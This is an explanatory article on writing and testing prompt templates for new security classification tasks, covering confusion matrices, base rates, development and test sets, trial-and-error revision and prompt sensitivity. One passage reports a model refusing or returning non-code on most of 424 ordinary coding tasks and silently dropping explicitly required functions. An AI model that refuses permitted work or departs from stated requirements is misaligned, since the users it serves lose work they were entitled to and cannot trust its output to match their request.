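# Designing prompts for new security tasks: how wording changes accuracy, and how templates are chosen and reported

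## Security tasks without a benchmark, and what a prompt template is

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to respond to the text it is given, which is called the prompt. Security teams can use such a model as a classifier by giving it a piece of code, a log entry or an alert and having it choose one of a few labels, such as "malicious" or "benign". This doesn't require training a new model, but someone has to write the instructions, and small differences in wording can change how often the model is right. For some tasks, researchers have published benchmarks, which are large collections of labelled cases that anyone can use to compare prompts. Many security tasks have no benchmark, so people write the prompt by trial and error and check it on a few dozen cases they labelled themselves.

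### From a case to a label

Most of the prompt stays the same from one case to the next. A prompt template (or "template") is that fixed text, with a slot for the case. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, describes a template as a function that takes what goes in the slot and returns a finished prompt. The template below is an invented example about install scripts, the commands that a software package runs on a developer's computer during installation.

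> You are a security analyst who reviews software packages. Decide whether the install script below is malicious or benign. A script is malicious if it steals data, gives an outsider access or does damage on purpose. A script that only compiles code or fetches the package's own files is benign.
>
> Example: a script that compiles the package's C++ files. Label: benign.
> Example: a script that sends the user's passwords to an unknown server. Label: malicious.
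>
> Script: {SCRIPT}
>
> Answer with one word, malicious or benign.

The template opens with a sentence that gives the model a role, followed by the task statement, the definitions of the two labels, two worked examples, the slot and the output format. Real templates often omit some of these parts. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, extracted 2,163 templates from open-source applications and sorted their contents into seven components. Task statements, context, output formats and constraints were the most common, ahead of roles and worked examples. Label definitions are not a separate component in that list. They should be in security work, because people disagree about what "malicious" covers and the template's writer has to choose a definition.

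Researchers call a template zero-shot if it has no worked examples and few-shot if it has some. Farr, Talty and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-in-the-Loop Systems*, tried both kinds on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One of their few-shot templates included five vulnerable and five harmless pieces of code before the piece the model had to judge.

Everything around the template is ordinary code. Martin, Coutinho and colleagues (2025) built a typical version in *Evaluating the Potential of Large Language Models in Security-Related Software Requirements Classification* to classify 5,503 software requirements, or statements of what a program must do, as security-related or not. A script put each requirement into the template and sent the result to the model. Every template included an instruction to answer in JSON, a text format that programs can easily read, so that code could extract the label and compare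 it with the one in the dataset.

The parser is the code that turns the model's text into a label, and it can misread a correct answer. A parser that searches for the word "malicious" will also find it in "this script is not malicious". If the model reasons before it answers, Schulhoff and colleagues note, the last label in the text may be a better choice than the first. Some answers can't be parsed at all. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, collected 73,150 responses in which models had to name the suspicious behaviours in a package. They analysed 50,892 and excluded the other 30% because of timeouts, formatting problems and execution errors. If they had counted the badly formatted answers as wrong, the same models with the same templates would have scored lower, so a score depends on the parser as well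 as the model and the template.

### What makes a task new

Martin and colleagues had three labelled datasets to work with, and earlier classifiers to compare their results against. A new security task is a security judgement for which no accepted public test set, baseline or known good prompt exists. (A baseline is the score of a simpler or older method, which a new method ought to beat.)

Packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, have long been able to include install scripts, which run commands during installation with the user's full privileges. Attackers use these scripts to steal credentials. GitHub (2026), in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, announced that version 12 of npm disables them by default and lets users approve specific ones, so someone has to decide which scripts to approve. The commands alone often don't show whether a script is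 malicious. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, point out that the same function call can start a build or open a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker types commands on the victim's machine. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) describes a search of install scripts for suspicious strings, including the download commands "curl" and "wget". The search found 74 packages, of which 11 were malicious.

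Alert triage requires a similar judgement at higher volume. A company's detection software raises alerts, and an analyst either closes each one or passes it on for deeper investigation. Labelling an attack "benign" lets it continue, since a closed alert may never be reviewed again, while a wrong "malicious" label wastes an analyst's time. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested models on this task. Existing benchmarks covered only related tasks, such as malware analysis or judging an alert whose evidence had already been selected, so they built their own from 1,247 alerts.

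Another example is detecting silent security patches, which are fixes that a software maker releases among ordinary updates without announcing that they close a vulnerability. *From LLMs to Agents* (2025) describes a fix from May 2023 that most users failed to apply promptly because it was unannounced. A model that could recognise such fixes from the changed code could be used to warn users.

People who take on tasks like these start without agreed labels. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) counts a package as malicious even if its harmful code is broken or its author put it there for research. A team that only wants to protect its own machines might count neither. Guo and colleagues had three experts review 7,787 package versions that earlier sources listed as malicious, which took about 287 hours and removed 1,367 of them. Their finished benchmark holds 13,708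 malicious and benign packages, so classifying whole packages is no longer such a new task. But the labels apply to packages, and a malicious package can have a harmless install script, so someone who judges scripts alone still has labelling to do.

The definition matters even more for security patches. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026) had experts check 200 code changes from a pool of earlier datasets. Some changes were labelled "security fix" but had no CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). The label was right for 66.7% of these if the definition required only a security-relevant pattern in the code, and for 28.8% if it also required that an attacker could exploit the flaw. A model that correctly rejects a mislabelled change is counted as wrong.

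Careful labelling is slow, so test sets stay small. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports alert-triage results on two sets, one of 100 alerts and one of 35. Only five of the 35 are real threats, so a single miss lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points. Cost also keeps test sets small. Ryan and colleagues had 4,070 Python packages, but they were testing 13 models with five kinds of prompt and three randomness settings, so they could afford to test detection on only 103 files, ten of them malicious.

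A missing baseline is easier to overlook. In the benchmark of Tsegai and colleagues, 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts come from just two detection rules for web servers, and those rules produced no benign alerts. A one-line program that flags only these two rules would catch 98% of the attacks with no false alarms. Their own system of several cooperating models caught 97%, with some false alarms. The comparison is unfair, because choosing the two rules requires seeing the labels, and real attacks would not be so concentrated in two rules. Still, anyone who saw only the 97% would probably think the test is harder than it is.

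A new security task also has no existing prompt to copy. According to Mao and colleagues, developers rely on their own expertise and on trial and error. Advice from one task may fail on the next. For example, worked examples helped in Farr and colleagues' tests but worsened the performance of most of the models that Ryan and colleagues tried.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Imagine a team, an invented one, that wants a model to screen install scripts before its developers approve them. The team has collected 200 scripts, 100 malicious and 100 benign. It uses 50 of them, half malicious, to work on the prompt, and puts the other 150 away. It then tries 20 templates. Each of the 20 is a candidate template, including those it discards. One candidate gives these results on the 50 scripts:

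| | Model answers "malicious" | Model answers "benign" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script is malicious | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| Script is benign | 6 | 19 | 25 |

This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right, which here is (22 + 19) / 50 = 82%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually malicious, or 22 / (22 + 6) = 79%. Recall is the share of malicious cases that the model flags, or 22 / (22 + 3) = 88%.

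Neither precision nor recall is enough to judge a classifier on its own. In the tests of Martin and colleagues, Gemma, a small open model from 2024, reached a recall of 0.98 with the zero-shot template, but its precision was only 0.18. This was barely better than flagging every requirement, which would have given a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.17, since about 17% of the requirements were security-related.

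F1 combines the two numbers into one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The invented team's F1 is 83%. F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything when positives are rare. Schulhoff and colleagues used a prompt to screen articles for their survey. On 100 hand-labelled articles, it had a precision of 89%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 81%.

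The base rate is the share of positive cases in the stream where the system will be used. The team made half of its collection malicious for convenience, but Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, holds about 73 benign packages for every malicious one. Suppose the team's scripts arrive in that proportion and the model makes mistakes at the same rates as in the table. Out of 7,400 scripts, 100 are malicious, and the model flags 88 of them. It also flags 24% of the 7,300 benign ones, which makes 1,752 false alarms. Precision falls from 79% to under 5%, though neither the model nor the template has changed. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that always answers "benign" would be right in 98.6% of cases. For this reason, Farr and colleagues, whose test code was about 10% vulnerable, use a form of F1 as their main measure and treat accuracy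 as a less informative extra.

The base rate is often uncertain. The PyPI figure is for whole packages in another registry, and scripts sent to a reviewer because they looked odd will be malicious more often. For security alerts, *CORTEX* (2025) cites studies in which nearly 99% were false alarms and industry reports that put the share at 40 to 45%. A model that would look useless if nearly 99% of alerts were false alarms would look quite good if the share were 40 to 45%.

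### Cases for writing the prompt and cases for testing it

The 50 scripts are the team's development set, the labelled cases it uses to write, revise or choose templates. Some studies set aside part of these cases as a validation set, used only for choosing. Loose and colleagues, who trained their models instead of only prompting them, used 60% of their data for training, 20% to pick the best version of each model and 20% for the final test. The invented team has no separate validation set, so it revises and chooses its templates on the same 50 scripts, as people with few labels tend to do.

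The 150 scripts are the held-out test set, labelled cases that play no part in writing or choosing the template. If the team looks at the mistakes on these scripts and rewords the template to fix them, the scripts become development cases.

Test cases kept in a separate file can still partly repeat the development set, because attackers copy their own scripts from package to package and near-copies can land on both sides. Loose and colleagues found a related effect when they kept all code from related projects on one side of the split. F1 on code changes fell by 16 to 28% compared with a random split. Public cases may also have been in the model's training data. When the same researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 bare code changes and no web access, it repeatedly replied with the correct CVE number. A team with fresh cases of its own is better off in this respect than one with a famous benchmark.

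Suppose the invented team reports that "our prompt reaches 82%". A reader can't tell from this what the team measured. The figure could be 41 of the 50 development scripts or 123 of the 150 held-out ones. It could come from the only template the team ever wrote or from the best of 20, and the best of 20 will usually score higher on the cases used to choose it than on new ones. The reader also can't tell how many of the scripts were malicious or how the team handled answers the parser could not read.

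## How a template is written and revised by trial and error

The invented team's first template was a single question, and its fourth scored 82%. Between them, the team repeated a loop that most prompt writers follow in some form: write a draft, run it on the development set, read the errors, guess at a cause, edit the template, run it again, and keep or revert the edit.

### Three edits to one template

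The first draft of the template is the question "Is this install script malicious or benign?" followed by the script. The model gets 28 of the 50 development scripts right and 12 wrong. For the other 10, it writes a paragraph about what the script does, and the parser, which looks for a label in the first word, finds none.

Unreadable answers and wrong answers need different fixes, so it makes sense to count them separately. Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 texts about elections into six kinds of manipulation, running each text six times. No run produced a usable answer for 13 texts with a zero-shot template and 476 with a template that added two worked examples per category. But 337 of the 476 were parsing errors. For example, the model wrote "Classification: Conspiracy" where the parser expected the category to come first. Someone who saw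 only the totals might drop the examples, although a clearer format instruction or a more tolerant parser might have made many of the answers usable. Rewording did not help the 13 texts that failed under the zero-shot template, which also got no response under the study's other two templates.

The team's first edit adds a line to the end of the template: "Answer with one word, malicious or benign." Now the parser can read all 50 answers, and 34 are correct.

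Of the 16 errors, 12 are false alarms, and eight of the 12 wrongly flagged scripts download a prebuilt program from the package's own release page. The team guesses that the model treats every download as an attack because the template never says what a harmless script may do. The team could also ask the model to explain its answers, as Schulhoff and colleagues did in a case study in their survey. They warn that such an explanation may be inaccurate, because a model has no access to its own internal processes. In either case, the team can test the guess only by revising the template and running the model again.

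The second edit adds a definition: "A script that only compiles code or fetches the package's own files is benign." This removes seven false alarms, but the model now misses two malicious scripts it caught before, both of which download from look-alike addresses.

The score still rises by five, to 39, and the team keeps the edit. A team that worried more about missed attacks than about false alarms might revert it, so it helps to decide before the rerun what counts as an improvement. This kind of damage is likely when people read only the errors. *From Errors to Rules* (2026) describes a program that runs the loop automatically and includes correctly classified cases along with the errors, because otherwise the new rules become too broad and break cases that the old prompt handled. A person can do the same by rereading some correct answers on similar scripts before writing a rule.

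The model now misses six attacks, four of which hide credential theft in a long list of build commands. For its third edit, the team adds two worked examples, a harmless compile script and a script that sends the user's passwords to an unknown server. The model then catches three more attacks but raises one new false alarm, on a script that sends a crash report to the package's author.

| Template | Attacks caught (of 25) | False alarms (of 25) | Unreadable answers | Right (of 50) |
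|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First draft | 17 | 9 | 10 | 28 |
| 2. One-word answer added | 21 | 12 | 0 | 34 |
| 3. Definition of "benign" added | 19 | 5 | 0 | 39 |
| 4. Two worked examples added | 22 | 6 | 0 | 41 |

### Which edits change the question

The definition of "benign" gave the model a rule about downloads that the first draft lacked, so it changed the question itself, while the one-word answer changed only how the team asked it. Prompt sensitivity is how much measured performance changes between templates that ask for the same thing, so a higher score that comes from redefining a label isn't evidence that the model is sensitive to phrasing.

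Clarifying the task also changes what is asked if the old wording was ambiguous, for instance about whether to judge the script alone or the whole package. Adding evidence, such as the address of the package's home page, changes it too, because the model then judges from different information. Fixing the output format or adding a role ("You are a security analyst") normally changes only how the question is asked. Worked examples can change either what is asked or only how it is asked. The password thief example illustrates a definition that everyone already shares, but labelling a crash report "benign" would settle a question that the definition leaves open.

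Developers seem to spend most of their effort on what a prompt asks for. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, examined 1,262 changed prompts from 243 open-source projects and divided the changes into 1,463 edits. Of these, 30.1% were additions, 25.5% were changes of meaning, 17.4% were rephrasings that kept the meaning, and 7.9% were formatting changes. Among edits to a particular part of the prompt, 60% concerned instructions and constraints, and only 3% concerned the role. Most of these edits came with new features, so developers were often giving the model a new task rather than correcting how it did an old one.

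Because people add more than they remove, templates grow and can start to contradict themselves. In one project, a developer changed the number in an instruction to write code in chunks of 400 lines to 150, but left a later line that asked for the next 400. Tests would catch some of these mistakes, but few projects have any. Of 101 projects that documented a prompt change, Tafreshipour and colleagues could run usable tests for seven. The model's output changed as intended in four, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often edits work, but the lack of tests suggests that many developers keep edits without checking them. Only 21.9% of the commit messages (the notes that developers attach to a change) mentioned the prompt at all.

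Some errors are better fixed outside the template. GitHub describes how its security researchers used language models to triage alerts from a code scanner. They read the false positives and extended the prompts to cover the causes. Reviewers who dismissed an alert for a reason the model had missed could also give the model that reason for later reviews. But when the model was asked to list the events that could start an automated job, it sometimes listed only some of them. The researchers moved this check into ordinary code, and the results became much more consistent. They credit the system with finding about 30 real vulnerabilities, but that count doesn't measure how many real flaws the model might dismiss because of the added reasons.

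### How much trial lies behind a published prompt

A prompt can become well known with almost no testing. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Sean Heelan (2025) describes finding a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3 model. He found it while testing o3 on a different flaw, which he had already found by hand in the kernel's file-sharing server. His prompt named the type of flaw to look for, explained the software and strongly urged the model to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He writes that he has "no idea if this helps" and compares his whole system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) to "saying a prayer", because he hadn't run enough evaluations to know whether it helped or hurt.

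The model found the known flaw in 8 of 100 runs on about 3,300 lines of code, and in 1 of 100 on about 12,000 lines. The new vulnerability appeared in the output of the runs on the larger amount of code. Success rates this low make it hard to tell whether an edit to the prompt helps. If an edit raised the true rate from 8% to 12%, the model would still find the flaw in eight or fewer of 100 runs about one time in seven. Heelan didn't need a good prompt to discover the new vulnerability, because he needed only one correct report and could check it himself. Anyone who copies the prompt because it succeeded may be copying instructions that had no effect.

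Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, revised their prompt in a few planned steps. They asked two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to write Python programs for 424 tasks that invite insecure code, such as running system commands. Their first system prompt told the model it was a senior software engineer and should give complete, correct solutions. With this prompt, GPT-4o refused or returned something other than code on 338 tasks, and Llama did so on 126.

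The researchers responded with four longer variants. The first demanded only code and added rules about style and format. The second also asked for secure code and named well-known security guidelines, and the third kept that request but dropped the names. The fourth warned that the program might face malicious input. GPT-4o's refusals and non-answers fell from 338 with the minimal prompt to 44 with the first variant, and stayed between 37 and 52 with the other three. Llama's fell from 126 to 51, then went to 115, 89 and 150, so a fix that works for one model may not work for another.

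Urmi and colleagues describe their variants as controlled conditions, each chosen to answer a particular question, not as successive attempts at a best prompt. But the variants changed several things at once. The first changed the format, style and task description, so it's unclear which of these stopped the refusals. Besides adding security advice, the second called the task "vulnerable" and dropped one of the instructions to return only code, so the advice may not have caused Llama's extra failures.

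The security wording also changed what GPT-4o built. In a sample of 15 tasks, it removed or replaced explicitly required unsafe functions in three tasks under the first variant and in nine or ten under the later ones. The share of its programs with a detected weakness fell only from 76.3% to 72.0%. Adding what looks like general advice ("write secure code") can therefore lead a model to drop explicit requirements while making its code only slightly more secure.

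The case study by Schulhoff and colleagues (2024) gives the most detailed log of this trial and error. Schulhoff, an experienced prompt writer, tried to make a model detect entrapment in posts from an online support forum. Entrapment is the feeling that there is no way out of an unbearable situation, and it helps to predict a suicidal crisis. He worked from a short description of the concept and 121 labelled posts, with another 100 posts reserved for testing. He recorded 47 steps over about 20 hours. F1 on the development posts rose from zero, when the model returned nothing the parser could use, to 0.53.

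At first, the model kept offering mental-health advice instead of a label, which stopped only when he switched to a different model. The first template he scored found every true case, but three quarters of its flags were wrong, which gave an F1 of 0.40. Adding ten labelled posts as worked examples raised this to 0.45. The model was still labelling too many posts as entrapment, so he told it to use that label only if the writer explicitly said they felt trapped. Recall fell from 0.91 to 0.33 in the version that introduced this rule along with several other changes.

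The rule was also a mistake, because clinical experts count entrapment that a writer only implies, and in most uses missing a person at risk is worse than raising a false alarm. Yet the rule stayed in the template that later scored best. Schulhoff and colleagues conclude that the prompt writer has to keep talking to people who know the field.

The best template also included a background email about the project's goals, which he had accidentally pasted in twice. With ten worked examples that included reasoning, this template reached a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.38, for the F1 of 0.53. Removing the second copy of the email lowered F1 to 0.45, and so did replacing the names in it with random ones. Rerunning the same template could change F1 by as much as 0.04, so these drops are larger than the noise he saw. But they come from first runs on about a hundred posts, and there's no good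 reason why a repeated email should help. The next ten variants he made by hand all scored lower. An automatic optimiser then produced a template that contained neither the email nor the rule about explicit statements, and it did much better than his on the test posts.

### Reading outputs changes the labels

The invented team took its 50 labels as given, but in practice, people who read a model's answers often change their minds about which ones are right. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine professionals who work with language models grade a model's output on the small task of picking out well-known people and things in tweets. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper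 nouns. Others thought of new criteria when they saw kinds of bad answer they hadn't expected. Some went back to change earlier grades, while one gave bad grades to answers they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

The study had only nine participants and one task, so it can't show how common this problem is. But the problem is still current, since *RubricCraft* (2026), which deals with criteria for automatic graders, cites the study as its closest precedent.

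A security label can be wrong, just as an opinion about tweets can. Heelan had written a fix for the flaw he found by hand, and he realised that it was insufficient only when he read o3's report on a new flaw. His fix failed because two connections can share a session, so one can still use a piece of memory just after the other has released it. Some of o3's earlier reports contained the same mistake, but others did not. If he had graded the proposed fixes against his own, he would have marked the better ones wrong.

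When the labels change, scores already in the log can't be compared with new ones. Suppose the invented team had decided, while reading false alarms, that a script which sends the user's name and computer name to the package's author is stealing data. Two of its "benign" scripts do this, and templates 3 and 4 flag both, so template 3 would rise from 39 right answers to 41 and template 4 from 41 to 43. The gain from the worked examples in template 4 would still be two, but comparing its new score with template 3's old one would show a gain of four.

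If the team has saved the model's answers, it can recompute every old score without running the model again. It has to apply the new rule to all 50 scripts, because if it rechecks only the errors, every label it changes will turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the score can only go up. The 150 held-out scripts also need to be labeled under the new rule, preferably by someone who hasn't seen the model's answers for them.

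Standards can also shift without anyone noticing. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned the program that selected the ideas to match the first ratings. The second set scored 0.29 points higher. But each researcher had also rated one unchanged idea in both rounds, and its average rating rose by 0.44. When Zhang and colleagues corrected for this rise, the gain disappeared. The rise is uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so standards may not have loosened at all, but without the repeated idea nobody would have had a reason to doubt the gain. A team that labels scripts in batches can use the same check by mixing a few old scripts into each new batch and seeing whether their labels change.

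### What the loop finds, and what it carries into the template

The loop is still a sensible way to begin. One pass over 50 short scripts costs little, takes perhaps an hour of reading and needs no benchmark. It is especially good for finding specification errors, where the template's wording doesn't match what its writer meant. Without a definition of "benign", the model would have raised the same false alarms on every new batch of scripts. The team found the cause by reading the 12 false alarms, and could not have found it from the accuracy figure alone. The loop can also expose wrong labels and faulty parsers, which rewording the template cannot fix.

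The weakness of this method is that each revision made after looking at an error can fit the template more closely to the development set. The request for a one-word answer adds almost none of this risk because it suits any script, but the definition of "benign" was based on eight particular scripts. A narrower rule, such as "downloads from GitHub release pages are benign", might have fixed the same eight errors, but it would have let through the next attacker who put malware on such a page. The team couldn't have told the good rule from the bad one using the development set.

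Teams can leave cases they copied into the template out of the score. When the writer of the entrapment prompt used labelled posts as worked examples, he scored the template on the remaining posts. But he wrote the rule about explicit statements after seeing how the model handled the development posts, and most of those posts still counted towards the score. The score can't be corrected for what he learned from them. The invented team has the same problem with its 50 scripts. The more of their errors it reads and fixes, the less reliable its development score is as a guide to performance on the 150 scripts it has put away. Trying 20 templates makes the score less reliable still, because one of them may score well by luck.

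## How much phrasing and format change a model's answers

Suppose the invented team now leaves the content of template 4 alone and changes only its wording and layout. It runs three new versions on the same 50 scripts and compares each with template 4:

| Version | Right (of 50) | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template 4 | 41 | | |
| A. One-word instruction moved to the top | 39 | 4 | 2 |
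| B. Task written as a question | 42 | 2 | 3 |
| C. Field names in capital letters | 38 | 4 | 1 |

The task is the same in every new version of the prompt, so any change in the score is prompt sensitivity. Other versions would give different numbers, so a sensitivity figure means little without the templates used to measure it.

The simplest measure is the spread, the best score minus the worst, which here is 42 − 38 = 4 scripts, or 8 percentage points. Adding templates can widen the spread but never narrow it. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically are from their average, depends less on a single bad template. For these four versions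 it is 1.6 scripts, or 3.2 points.

Neither measure shows changes that cancel out. Version A scores only two lower than template 4, but six scripts changed outcome between them. This number of changed outcomes, called churn, matters to a security team because a newly missed attack does damage even if the model now catches a different one.

People choosing between models also want to know whether the wording changes how the models rank. *AlienBench* (2026), which has models imagine a creature under six wordings of the request, measures this with the Spearman rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if two wordings put the models in the same order and −1 if they reverse the order.

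### Other reasons for a score to move

Some of the differences in the table could appear even if wording had no effect, because models usually pick their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. As a result, the score can change when the same template is run again on the same cases, which is called run-to-run variation.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much rerunning and rewording a prompt change the grades that models give to other models' answers. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when all the grades match and 0 when they match no more often than by chance. With the temperature near zero, five runs of the same prompt had a kappa of 0.89, while five wordings of it had an average kappa of 0.40 (they also give a lower figure, 0.24). But at a temperature of 0.7, runs of an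 identical prompt had a kappa of only 0.39, so repeating a prompt changed the grades about as much as rewording it did near zero. A team that runs each version once at a high temperature can't tell whether the wording or random variation changed the grades.

The choice of cases adds sampling error. Version A lost four scripts and gained two. If each of those six changes was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time, so the team has no good evidence that version A is worse. Sampling error also inflates the spread between the best and worst wordings. Suppose ten wordings are equally good in the long run, and each has an even chance of getting each of ten borderline scripts right. The best and worst would differ by about five scripts on average, a spread of ten points without any real difference in quality.

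### Rewordings and new tasks

Two templates define the same task if a careful person would give every case the same label under both. By this test, adding "report only exploitable flaws" to a template for finding security patches usually creates a new task. In the expert review by Loose and colleagues, such a requirement changed the correct answer for more than a third of one group of code changes.

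The same phrase is just a rewording if the template already defines a vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker can exploit, though the word "only" might still make the model more reluctant to flag anything. If the template asks for "vulnerabilities" without defining them, it is harder to judge whether the phrase is a rewording, because some readers will assume that a vulnerability must be exploitable and others won't. Adding the phrase settles this, so a change in the score may mean that the model had been answering a different, reasonable version of the question.

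Researchers who collect templates have to make the same judgement. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) started from a public collection of human-written templates and removed those that changed the task or had no findable answer. One removed template had models identify what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and counted only "other location" as correct. Every model would fail on such a template and so look sensitive to wording.

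People don't always agree on what counts as the same meaning. In *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), annotators checked rewordings written by two models. Their agreement (kappa) on whether a rewording was valid was 0.76 for one model and 0.92 for the other when prepositions were changed, but only 0.23 and 0.16 when synonyms were used. Rewording also affects human labellers. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators considered the guidelines equivalent. So it would be unreasonable to expect a model's answers never to change when a prompt is reworded.

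### Large differences in early studies

Sclar and colleagues kept the words of each prompt the same and changed only capitalization, spacing, numbering style and separators such as colons and line breaks, which avoids most disputes over whether the prompts still mean the same thing. They tested ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in the prompt. On LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats for a task.

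The median spread was 7.5 points, though later papers tend to quote the 76-point figure. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats, with a maximum of 56. Even a typical spread of six or seven points is enough to hide a real improvement or make a useless edit look good.

Formats also changed which model scored higher. If either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points under a different format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 cases, so sampling error doesn't explain most of them. According to Sadrieh's summary, Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found that different paraphrases also changed the ranking of models, in tests of 20 models on 39 tasks with more than 6.5 million test items.

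*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) shows how much wording could matter for a stronger model. The study used a version of GPT-4 to judge whether documents were relevant to a search. Thomas and colleagues wrote 42 paraphrases of their best template and compared the model's labels with those of trained assessors on 3,000 documents. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.64 for the original template and ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 for the paraphrases. They could not tell from the wording which versions would do better or why.

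But one of the paraphrases printed in the paper, which reached 0.72, uses a slightly different criterion for a score of 0. Under the original prompt, a page gets 0 if it contains nothing the reader would use in a report on the topic. The paraphrase reserves 0 for a page that has "nothing to do with the topic or the report". A page on the right topic with no useful information gets 0 under the original but doesn't fit the paraphrase's description of a 0. Some of the improvement may come from this different definition of relevance.

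### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Some studies use a strict parser that rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form. Others use likelihood scoring, in which a program looks up the probability the model assigns to each answer option and takes the most probable one as its choice, without the model writing an answer. Either method can give a low score to a model that would have answered correctly in its own words.

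The invented team saw a simple version of this when adding "Answer with one word" to its first draft raised the score from 28 to 34. If someone read the ten paragraphs that the parser rejected and found the right label in six of them, the first draft would also score 34. The whole gain would then have come from giving the parser answers it could read.

Sclar and colleagues' results also depended on how they scored answers. When they ranked the options by probability on one task, the format with colons after "passage" and "answer" scored 4% and the one without colons scored 83%. When they checked the text the model wrote, the format with colons scored 61% and the one without scored 33%. Checking the written text also gave larger spreads overall, with medians between 12 and 28 points depending on the model.

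Hua and colleagues tested their argument on seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and six sets of questions. They wrote 12 templates for each kind of question and scored the answers in two ways. One was each set's usual method, such as likelihood scoring. The other was to give a second model the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and ask whether the response matched the answer.

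On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2, an open model, ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. A model judge wasn't always necessary, since on mathematics problems a carefully written parser that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

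In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) later found the same kind of error. When they asked five small models to reason before answering, accuracy on science questions fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. Their scorer had looked for the answer in the first character or the last line, and changing only the scorer reversed most of the drop. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) addresses a related problem in likelihood scoring, where an option's exact phrasing affects its probability. Scoring each option by its best paraphrase narrowed the gap between English and Spanish versions of the same tests, including on open models with up to 120 billion parameters.

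The argument is convincing for the largest swings, but it doesn't explain all of the sensitivity. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each set. Even with human scoring, only 73% of the questions got answers that were all right or all wrong across the 12 templates. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%. The averages were stable because gains on some questions mostly cancelled out losses on others.

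Parsing errors are also unlikely to explain the results of Thomas and colleagues. In their main comparison of 32 templates, only 90 of 96,000 outputs were unreadable, yet kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Those templates differed in content as well as wording, but so few unreadable outputs suggest that parsing wasn't the main problem with the paraphrases either.

Replacing the parser with a model can make results sensitive to the wording of the grading prompt. When Subasic and colleagues reworded the grading prompt for answers to factual questions, the rank positions of the four graded models changed in 43.3% of comparisons. On one set of dialogues, rewording the prompt never changed the rankings. These results don't refute Hua and colleagues, whose judge agreed closely with people but had the simpler task of deciding whether two answers matched. Still, the grading prompt needs testing too.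 A task with two one-word labels can mostly avoid this problem because ordinary code can read the answer reliably.

### Stable averages and changing answers

More recent studies often find small changes in average accuracy but much larger changes in individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions about facts and mathematics and tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and six open Qwen 3 models. They filtered out rewordings that changed a question's meaning and turned off random sampling. Accuracy usually moved by no more than about five points, but for up to 23% of questions, the outcome under the original wording differed from the most common outcome across all wordings.

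On the factual questions, "not attempted" counted as a separate outcome from right and wrong. GPT-3.5 had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on one set where it got only 9% right, so some of the changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. For a security team, this would be the difference between a wrong label and a case the system hands to a person.

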